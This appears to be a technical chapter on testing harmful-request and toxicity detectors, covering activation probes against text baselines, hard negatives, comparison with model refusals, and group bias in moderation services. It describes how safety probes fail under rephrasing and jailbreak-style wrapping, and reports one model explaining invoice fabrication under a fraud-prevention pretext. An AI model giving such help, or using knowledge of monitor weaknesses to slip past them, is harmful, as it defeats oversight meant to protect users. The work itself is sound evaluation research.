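A high score on held-out examples from the training dataset is weak evidence that a detector has learned the behaviour. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes reached an F1 score of 99 per cent on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but only 83 per cent on BeaverTails and 84 per cent on Aegis 2.0. Each dataset had its own training and test examples, so the gaps don't come from moving a probe to new data. WildJailbreak may be easier. Khatri and colleagues used only its plain prompts, without the disguised attacks, and didn't measure how well a classifier would do from the words alone. The 99 per cent could come from a probe that detects harm or from one that detects the dataset's vocabulary.

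The usual test splits one dataset at random, so the training and test examples share the habits of whoever wrote them. Suppose the developer of the programming chatbot gets 300 insulting replies by telling a model to be rude and takes 300 harmless ones from ordinary use. If most of the rude replies are short, a detector can learn to flag short replies. It will do just as well on the held-out examples but fail on real traffic, where many short replies are harmless.

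Datasets of prompts are easy to tell apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) covers 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, and reports that a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6 per cent accuracy. The source often reveals the label. Of the 13 benchmarks in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious inputs, five contain only malicious prompts and four contain only harmless ones.

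### A text-only baseline

The easiest check is to train a simple classifier on the words of the same examples, using the same split. Many researchers use TF-IDF features, which give less weight to common words. In the basic form, a word's value in a text is its count times ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 600 replies, a word that occurs in every reply gets a weight of ln 1 = 0, and if "idiot" occurs in 60 of them, it gets ln 10 ≈ 2.3. A logistic regression on these values is the text-only counterpart of a linear probe.

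*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a naive Bayes classifier at detecting harmful requests. The tests used many pairings of a set of harmful prompts with a set of ordinary questions or instructions. Probes on the last token's activations were right more than 98 per cent of the time. The naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how typical each word or short phrase is of either class, was right 84 to 100 per cent of the time, and usually more than 95 per cent.

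A near tie like this leaves open whether the probe detects harm or vocabulary, and it doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words as the baseline. To find out which the probe detects, the developer needs examples whose words don't predict the label.

Prompt length alone can partly separate harmful examples from harmless ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) scored prompts only by their number of tokens. These scores separated the harmful instructions in AdvBench from the ordinary ones in Alpaca with an AUC of 0.69. Many probe studies use these two datasets as their harmful and harmless examples. On prompts that resemble each other more closely, the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing.

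### XSTest and OR-Bench

Those closer prompts came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. According to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the safe prompts come in ten types of 25, including homonyms, figurative language, definitions and historical events. The unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. A detector that flags every prompt containing "kill" would wrongly flag the safe one.

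OR-Bench is larger but doesn't pair its safe prompts with matching unsafe ones. Its "hard" subset contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe. The same process judged another 655 prompts toxic, so any mistakes it made are also mistakes in the test's labels.

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. But a detector that passes XSTest can still fail on harder examples. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained difference-of-means probes on AdvBench and Alpaca for five models and tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic. One request might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

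The probes had an AUC of at least 0.996 on easier data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs. But the harmless request in one pair often scored higher than the harmful request in another, so no single threshold could separate harmful and harmless requests well. With thresholds set on the easier data, the probes flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless requests in the pairs, although they rarely flagged the safe prompts in XSTest.

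### Holding out whole datasets and prompt types

Developers can also test a detector on a dataset left out of its training, so that it can't benefit from that dataset's quirks. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does this for each dataset in turn. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares this method with ordinary cross-validation for probes on four models. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher, on a scale of 100, which means that much of the probes' apparent skill came from learning the datasets' quirks.

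A test set that contains only harmful prompts can't reveal false positives, so it needs harmless prompts from elsewhere. *Prompted to Discriminate* compares the malicious prompts in each benchmark with one shared pool of harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one set of harmful prompts, then tested them on two other harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes were almost perfect on their own datasets but flagged only 0 to 43 per cent of the prompts in the new ones. Since the new sets contain only harmful prompts, these figures are true positive rates at a fixed threshold. A probe whose scores all dropped on the new data could do this badly and still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The results rule out using these probes as they were, but AUC, which measures ranking, would be a better test of whether they had learned anything about harm.

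The same problem can arise inside a single dataset. If the training set includes "How can I kill a Python process?", a probe has already been trained on the alarming word that appears in a similar test prompt. Tsatsos therefore held out each safe type of XSTest prompt together with its unsafe counterpart. With this split, probes trained on instruction-tuned models reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95. Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation on the English XSTest prompts and got 0.997. The two studies used different models and extracted activations differently, so the split probably explains only part of the gap.

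### Functional tests and small edits

A developer can't see from an overall score which mistakes a detector makes. Functional tests group short examples by the phenomenon each one isolates, so the developer can check the error rate for each group. HateCheck, a test suite of this kind for hate speech detectors, includes negated hate, counterspeech, and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs can silence the people the detector is supposed to protect.

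The developer of the programming chatbot could write a small suite for insults:

| Reply | Insult? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | yes | the plain case |
| "You are not an idiot, this error is confusing." | no | negation |
| "Nobody should call a beginner an idiot for asking." | no | counterspeech |
| "The variable named idiot is never set." | no | another use of the word |
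| "A child could have found this bug, but I suppose you tried." | yes | an insult without a rude word |

A detector that relies on the word "idiot" gets only the first reply right. The developer needs many examples of each kind to measure error rates, and should vary the wording so that a detector can't pass by recognising one sentence pattern. Passing these tests is still limited evidence that the detector recognises the behaviour, because real conversations contain problems that nobody thought to include.

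A more direct test is to change the meaning of a real example while keeping most of its words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 per cent of the edited prompts. GPT-4o then rephrased the edited prompts from two of the datasets without changing their meaning. The probes had flagged 64 to 79 per cent of these prompts before the rephrasing, and flagged at most 17 per cent afterwards.

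This is good evidence that the probes depended heavily on phrasing. However, the editing instructions called for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some edited prompts were probably nonsense. Rephrasing may have lowered the scores partly by turning odd sentences into normal ones.

Wang and colleagues also asked the same models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench, where the transferred probes had missed most of the harmful prompts. So the models could recognise the harm even though the probes trained on narrow data hadn't learned a reliable sign of it in the activations. The researchers don't report the models' accuracy on the edited prompts, which were a harder test.

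### Do probes beat the words?

Tsatsos, an independent researcher, tested whether probes can add anything to a text-only baseline when a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it is safe. He used base models (models before chat training) from four families. For each, he trained a logistic regression on XSTest, using the average activations of the last eight prompt tokens at one layer. The best text-only baseline used runs of three to five characters as features and had an AUC of 0.728 on held-out prompt types. Prompt length alone gave 0.508.

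He then trained the probes and the baseline on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, where the baseline's AUC was 0.640. The last three columns give the share of prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold. The threshold is a score (w·x + b) of zero, which corresponds to an estimated 50% probability that the prompt is unsafe. The ordinary prompts are 500 instructions from Alpaca.

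| Base model | XSTest AUC (lead over text) | OR-Bench AUC (lead over text) | Toxic flagged | Harmless but alarming flagged | Ordinary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 (0.15) | 0.747 (0.11) | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 (0.18) | 0.669 (0.03) | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 (0.17) | 0.702 (0.06) | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 (0.20) | 0.840 (0.20) | 81% | 29% | 0% |

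On XSTest, every probe beat the baseline on every held-out group of prompts, which is hard to explain if probes only detect alarming words. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead shrank for three of the four models, and for Llama it was small enough that the two confidence intervals overlap. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to how dangerous a prompt seemed.

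The choice of harmless examples made a large difference. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with the ordinary instructions instead of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, every probe's AUC was at least 0.944. A developer who tested only with the ordinary instructions would have missed the problem.

The study used only 450 training prompts, and OR-Bench's labels aren't an independent measure of harm. The baseline was also fairly weak. It used character counts, so it could learn about language only from those prompts, while a probe also draws on what the model learned in pretraining. A text classifier built on another pretrained model would be a fairer baseline.

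Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two models trained from the same base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples from its larger R1 model. The AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

The probes kept working even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along its weight vector w, so movement at right angles to w has no effect. If the two classes formed equal round clouds and the only change were a rotation by θ, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, which suggests that some of the rotation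 didn't affect them.

Although the AUC was stable, the probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the distilled models, up from 29 to 42 per cent on the base models.

### Comparing probes with the model's own refusals

When a chatbot refuses a request, it has in effect classified it as harmful, so a probe for harmful requests is most useful as an independent check if it catches those the model would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether detectors do this on 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 activation-based detectors, which they call readers, with text classifiers and the models' refusals.

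The readers include linear probes, small neural networks and Latent Guard, an earlier method that compares a prompt's activations with two averages:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

As before, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two classes, which here are harmful and harmless prompts. The cos function measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The original recipe uses 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

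Each reader used the activations at either the last token of the user's instruction or the last formatting token before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by the end of the instruction. At the last formatting token it is about to produce the first word of its reply, so the activations there can also reflect whether it will refuse.

On prompts similar to the training data, every reader had an AUC of at least 0.998, and even TF-IDF scored 0.96 to 0.98. The main test therefore used 2,248 prompts whose wording suggested the wrong label. The 1,712 harmful prompts included misspelled requests, requests with a persuasive justification and jailbreaks. The 536 harmless prompts were ordinary questions written in the style of a jailbreak and requests with alarming words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

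A detector can catch more harmful prompts simply by flagging more prompts, so Mishra and colleagues matched each detector's number of false alarms to the model's. For example, if a model refused 24 of the 536 harmless prompts, they set each detector's threshold so that it also flagged 24. They then compared the shares of harmful prompts caught. The table gives medians over the 15 models. The trained detectors, except Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3, were trained on 2,000 examples per class.

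| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Neural network probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 36.0% |
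| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |

The sentence embeddings come from a separate, much smaller encoder and are the stronger text baseline missing from Tsatsos's study. They did about as well as the probes at the end of the instruction, so much of a probe's lead over word counts may come from using any pretrained language model, rather than from access to the model being monitored.

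Latent Guard did best just before the reply, where it caught 44 per cent of harmful prompts and the refusals caught 32 per cent. The median gain across models was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard caught clearly more than the refusals in 12 models and clearly fewer in none.

### Why the gain follows the refusal decision

Mishra and colleagues argue that this version of Latent Guard mostly detects the model's own plan to refuse. Their main evidence comes from prompts that one model refuses and another answers. Suppose model A refuses prompt 1 and answers prompt 2, while model B does the reverse. If the detectors on both models score how harmful the text looks, they will rank the two prompts the same way, which will match one model's refusals and contradict the other's. If each detector instead tracks its own model's plan to refuse, each ranking will match that model's refusals.

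The researchers measure this with

Π = AUC_A + AUC_B − 1

where AUC_A is how well the detector on model A predicts A's refusals on the disputed prompts, and AUC_B is the same for B. In the example, two identical rankings give 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and two detectors that each follow their own model give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

For Latent Guard, Π was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word scored 0.49. Of the 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 had median gains of 4 to 10 percentage points over the refusals. The others had a Π of 0.18 or less and gained at most 3 points.

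Two further results support this explanation. Detectors built only to separate refused requests from answered ones caught about as much as Latent Guard. Training on more examples labelled for harm also worsened a linear probe that read the position just before the reply. With 100 examples per class, the probe caught 8.2 points more than the refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. More harm labels should have helped if the useful signal at that position were a judgment of harm.

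A detector that only copies the model's refusal decision can still beat the refusals at identifying harmful requests, because its score is continuous. When the model nearly refuses a request but then answers, the result counts as an answer, but the detector can still give the request a fairly high score. The researchers also identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or unrecognised refusals, so some of the detector's advantage comes from errors in the phrase search rather than errors by the model.

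At least part of the gain is real. The researchers read the openings of 12 replies to harmful prompts that the detector flagged but the phrase search had counted as answered, and three or four complied outright. But a detector that follows the refusal decision will tend to miss requests the model is fully willing to answer. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-12B explained how people fabricate invoices when the request claimed to be about preventing fraud, and none of the detectors the researchers tried on this example flagged it.

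The title's claim is broader than the evidence. The study didn't test probes that combine several tokens, such as the attention probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, even though a judgment of harm could be spread over many positions. Each threshold was also based on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts. Still, the results give developers good reason to compare any probe for harmful requests with the model's refusals before relying on the probe as a separate safeguard.

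### What hard negatives add to training

The same study contains the best evidence that probes can detect something text classifiers miss. On harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the linear probe at the end of the instruction had an AUC 0.11 higher than logistic regression on sentence embeddings, and the advantage held in all 15 models. The probe needed 2,000 training examples per class to achieve this advantage.

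The larger training sets included many harmless requests that sound harmful. When the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, probes trained on these sets caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. The neural network on sentence embeddings gained only about 3 points from the same training examples. The harmless requests evidently helped the probes learn that words like "murder" can be harmless.

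They didn't learn the same thing about jailbreak-style wrapping. At that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction flagged 59 per cent of the harmless questions in such wrapping, while the models refused only 4 per cent of them. Training on one kind of hard negative doesn't stop a detector from wrongly flagging another, so a developer should include every kind that real users are likely to write. Schwarz reports a similar benefit from training on close matches, with probes trained on his same-topic pairs able to separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones in all three models he tried.

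### Applying the tests to toxic replies

Nearly all of this evidence is about harmful requests. The main exception is Khatri and colleagues' result on BeaverTails, which consists of questions and answers. A probe could outperform a word-based classifier by a quite different margin on toxic replies, and that margin probably varies between open insults and sarcasm.

The tests carry over with small changes. For a detector of insulting replies, the hard negatives should be replies that quote an insult, argue against one or use a rude word as a variable name. The positives should include polite insults. Baselines should include a classifier on word counts and one on sentence embeddings, both trained on the same replies as the probe.

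A developer should also train a classifier on the users' questions alone. If researchers collected the insulting replies by sending the model hostile messages, the question may predict the label. A probe trained on the reply's activations can then pick up the question's hostility, because those activations also depend on the question. If the question-only classifier does nearly as well as the probe, the dataset probably needs insulting replies to friendly questions and polite replies to hostile ones.

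## Finding and reducing bias against groups of people

Early toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. If 9.6 per cent of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

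0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

For "atheist", the same calculation gives about 0.09, close to the average.

The detector learns a large weight for "gay" even if annotators labelled every comment correctly, because many of the people who used the word on those pages were insulting someone and only about 270 harmless comments contained it.

Civil Comments has the same imbalance. Borkan and colleagues asked crowd workers to label the groups mentioned in 450,000 of its comments, so that phrases such as "same-sex marriage" counted as well as single words. Across the dataset, 8.0 per cent of comments were toxic. The share was 13.7 per cent for comments that mentioned women, 21.3 per cent for transgender people and 28.4 per cent for gay people.

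### When the labels are wrong

African American English (AAE) is a set of dialects common among Black Americans, though not limited to them. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective scored the first sentence at 0.95 and the second at 0.06, as Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) show in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. The labels are part of the problem, because annotators who don't know the dialect may mark harmless sentences as offensive.

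The researchers took two public datasets of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more often annotators had labelled it offensive (r = 0.42) in the first dataset or abusive (r = 0.36) in the second. A classifier trained on the first dataset wrongly labelled 46 per cent of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English. For a classifier trained on the second dataset, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26 per cent for AAE and 4.5 per cent for white-aligned English.

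Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias. The first classifier matched the annotators' labels on 94 per cent of AAE tweets and only 88 per cent of white-aligned ones, probably because the annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier labelled them the same way.

Estimating dialect from words is imprecise, so the researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race or ethnicity. On average, the first classifier gave tweets by Black authors a 20 per cent probability of being offensive, and tweets by white authors 13.5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that treating this gap as bias assumes the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

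Annotators' beliefs affect their labels too. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts (five anti-Black, five in AAE and five containing swearing) and then answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist (r = −0.57) and only slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist (r = 0.09).

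White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. This makes it doubtful that recruiting more Black annotators would be enough to fix labels for AAE. Familiarity with the dialect may matter more, but the study didn't measure it directly.

A second part of the study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, also compared annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings from annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings from annotators low in racist beliefs (0.17). The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

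### Uneven language coverage

A detector can also treat speakers of different languages unequally. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, according to Hartmann and colleagues, whose history of the service cites *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021). The classifier may have seen the Hindi word too rarely in training to learn its meaning.

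Poor coverage of a language can lead to high toxicity scores as well as low ones. Nogara, Pierri and Cresci (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective rated German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages. The difference persisted across translations, topics and data sources, so it is unlikely that the German text was actually more toxic. A forum that used one threshold for every language would probably flag more harmless posts in German and miss more abuse in Hindi.

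### Measuring the gap

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 12 per cent of 1,000 harmless comments that mention a particular group, and 3 per cent of 10,000 other harmless comments. That makes 120 + 300 = 420 false alarms in 11,000 comments, an overall false positive rate of 3.8 per cent. The overall rate doesn't show that false alarms are four times as likely for comments that mention the group. These comments make up 9 per cent of the harmless comments but 29 per cent of the false alarms.

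A developer should therefore report the true and false positive rates for each group, along with the number of examples used to calculate each rate. With 1,000 comments, the standard error of the 12 per cent rate is about 1 percentage point. With 50 comments it would be 4.6 points, so sampling error could hide a real gap between groups or produce a false one.

Dixon and colleagues tested identity terms (words that name a group) with 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". They summarised the differences between terms as

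false positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

where FPR is the false positive rate over all the sentences and FPR_t is the rate for sentences containing term t. A sum of zero means that every term has the same rate. The sum depends on the threshold, though, and a developer may not have chosen one yet.

Borkan and colleagues avoid this with three versions of AUC, which differ in the toxic and harmless comments they compare.

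| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC | don't mention it | mention it | false alarms for the group |
| BNSP AUC | mention it | don't mention it | missed attacks on the group |

The abbreviations stand for "background positive, subgroup negative" and "background negative, subgroup positive", where the background is every comment that doesn't mention the group.

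In a small example, two harmless comments that mention the group score 0.50 and 0.70, and two toxic ones score 0.90 and 0.95. In the background data, two harmless comments score 0.05 and 0.10, and two toxic ones score 0.60 and 0.80. Both toxic comments about the group outscore every harmless comment, so the subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. But the harmless comment at 0.70 outscores the toxic background comment at 0.60, so only three of four pairs are in the right order and the BPSN AUC is 0.75. As a result, no single threshold separates all the toxic comments from all the harmless ones.

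On template sentences containing "homosexual", Perspective's first toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. It separated attacks on gay people from harmless sentences about them very well, but it often rated the harmless ones more toxic than attacks on other groups. A developer who checked only the subgroup AUC would have missed this problem.

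Borkan and colleagues also compare harmless comments about the group with harmless background comments. Their *negative average equality gap* is the probability that a comment from the first set outscores one from the second, minus one half, so it is zero when neither set tends to score higher. It detects shifts too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. Such shifts may still matter if a moderator reviews comments in order of score.

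With many groups, a simple average of the AUCs can conceal one very bad result. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) uses a measure from Jigsaw's public competition on unintended bias, which combines them with a power mean:

M = ((1/N) Σ_s m_s^p)^(1/p)

Here m_s is the AUC for group s, N is the number of groups, and a negative p gives low AUCs more influence. For two groups with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.78, while the power mean with p = −5 is 0.68. The developer still needs each group's AUC to find out which group has the low one.

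### Do current moderation services still have these biases?

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table gives the results for two of their four datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Most hateful statements in ToxiGen are implicit, with no slurs or swearwords.

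| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

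At least one of the OpenAI figures for ToxiGen must be wrong, because the two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81 per cent on a balanced set, but the researchers report 70 per cent. The results may also overstate how well all five services perform, since these tests used only texts on which all annotators agreed. Perspective had a further advantage on Civil Comments, because the annotators had followed Perspective's labelling guidelines.

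Results for individual groups were sometimes far worse. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

A detector's results can differ between groups because of the texts as well as the detector, since one group may have more borderline examples. The audit therefore also used counterfactual pairs, in which the second sentence was identical to the first except that a term for a minority was replaced with one for the majority. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. The difference was 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", and sentences with terms for Latino people usually scored lower than those with "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

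The older finding about identity terms still held in 2024, though the size of the bias varied widely by service and group. The labels in common datasets continue to contribute to it. In HateXplain, one of the four datasets in the audit, 85 per cent of the sentences containing one of the neutral minority terms were labelled "hate speech".

Audit results can go out of date without warning. OpenAI, for example, now serves its moderation model under a "latest" label and may replace the underlying model at any time, according to Hartmann and colleagues' history of Perspective. Some open alternatives have inherited biases. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, carries a developer warning about bias against vulnerable minorities.

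The audit didn't cover guard models. A developer can write "naming a group is not an attack" into a guard's policy, but this doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The developer could use the same counterfactual pairs to test whether the guard follows the instruction.

### Missed hate against the same groups

Perspective made the opposite error on ToxiGen, missing three quarters of the hateful statements while flagging almost none of the harmless ones. One statement in the dataset claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist but contains no slur and doesn't name a race.

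A detector that relies on identity terms and rude words will flag a gay man's description of himself because of one word, and miss an attack that avoids such words. The audit found that pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" made the services more likely to judge hateful statements harmless. Paraphrased or unfamiliar names for a group accounted for another 8 to 15 per cent of the misses that the researchers classified by hand.

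ToxiGen's statements come from GPT-3, but the services also missed hateful posts written by people. On a collection of real posts with implicit stereotypes, they missed between 22 per cent (Google) and 55 per cent (Perspective) of the hateful ones. Google missed the fewest, but it also flagged half of the harmless posts.

Some of these misses were due to the threshold rather than a failure to recognise hate. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly often, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them. Google's ranking was poor, with an AUC of only 0.65, and changing the threshold would not improve it.

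Some of the counted errors were actually mistakes in the labels. The researchers read 928 texts that a service had flagged but that were labelled as not hateful, and judged that 2 to 13 per cent of them, depending on the service, were hateful. Of 1,086 texts that the services had apparently missed, they judged 7 to 12 per cent harmless. Before treating a small gap between groups as bias, a developer should read a sample of the errors behind it.

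### Balancing the training data

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles. For each affected term, they added sentences containing it until the same proportion of examples with the term were toxic as in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because the imbalance was greater in short ones. They assumed that article text was harmless, and in a check of 1,000 examples, 99.5 per cent were.

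They added 4,620 examples, under 4 per cent of the original dataset. As a control, they trained other models with the same number of random examples added.

| Training data | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| With random additions | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| Balanced | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

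The false positive sums exceed the number of terms, about 50. Each term adds at most 1 to a single model's sum, so the figures must combine several models. If they combine all ten models that the researchers trained for each condition, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before balancing and about 11 points after. This is a useful gain for very little labelling, but most of the gap remained.

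Jigsaw later used the method in Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared the first toxicity model with the sixth and found that the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" on the template sentences had risen from 0.43 to 0.91. But a harmless sentence containing "gay" still got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence about another group roughly 97 per cent of the time. The improvement on real comments was clear for short ones but small across all lengths. Results didn't improve for groups such as Black and Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

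Adding only harmless examples could also make a detector miss attacks that mention the group. Dixon and colleagues found no sign of this, but their toxic templates were blunt, such as "I hate all [term]". The developer should repeat the test with implicit attacks.

#### Reweighting

When no suitable extra text exists, a developer can give the harmless examples more weight in the training loss. Out of 100 Wikipedia comments containing "gay", about 58 were toxic and 42 harmless. To bring the toxic share down to 9.6 per cent, each harmless comment needs a weight w such that

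58 / (58 + 42w) = 0.096

which gives w ≈ 13. Reweighting adds no labelling cost, but 270 harmless comments would then do the work of 3,500. Any quirk they share, such as coming from a few long discussions, would count 13 times as much. New examples are the safer choice if the developer can get them.

#### Counterfactual pairs in training

Another way to balance the data is to copy each example and change the group it mentions. If "My gay colleague fixed the bug" is labelled harmless, the developer adds "My straight colleague fixed the bug" with the same label. The developer can also add a penalty to the training loss, λ(p − p′)², where p and p′ are the detector's scores for the two sentences and λ sets how strongly training pushes the scores together.

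The method assumes that swapping the group doesn't change the label. This assumption often fails for toxic text, because a stereotype about one group may be meaningless when applied to another. For this reason, the 2025 audit used 34 pairs of neutral terms, and it describes toxic pairs as difficult to construct.

#### Doing without a list of terms

All of these methods depend on a list of terms or groups, so they don't help groups that the developer left out. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) replaces the list with a training penalty, based on the model's attention, that discourages the model from relying on a few words. The method could still leave some groups worse off than others, so the developer needs group labels for testing, even if not for training.

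*Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019) reports that balancing a dataset to remove its bias completely can make the results worse. A developer should increase the correction in steps and check the false positive and false negative rates for each group after each step.

### Why dialect needs better labels

Balancing the training data works for identity terms because the labels are mostly right. Annotators will usually label "I am a gay man" as harmless, so the detector only needs more sentences like it. But if annotators mark 40 of 100 harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, having them label 100 more such tweets would add about 40 more wrong labels.

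Automatic debiasing methods have the same weakness. They may give less weight to examples that are easy to classify from surface features, or discourage the detector from using particular words, but they still treat the labels as correct. They can't tell from the labels alone whether a tweet is offensive or an annotator misunderstood it. Dialect also involves spelling, grammar and many ordinary words, so balancing a short list of terms is not enough. If the test set has the same faulty labels, the method may appear to improve the detector without making any difference that speakers of African American English would notice.

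Giving annotators more information is a way to address bias in the labels themselves. Sap and colleagues (2019) collected new ratings for 1,351 tweets. Some annotators saw only the tweet, while others also saw either its estimated dialect or instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

| Information given | Could offend someone | Offensive to the annotator |
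|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the first kind of rating, but only the information about race significantly reduced the second. Providing this information takes only a dialect estimate and a few extra lines of instructions. However, three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the labels change, but not that they become more accurate. Asking AAE speakers to label a sample of the same tweets would be a good check.

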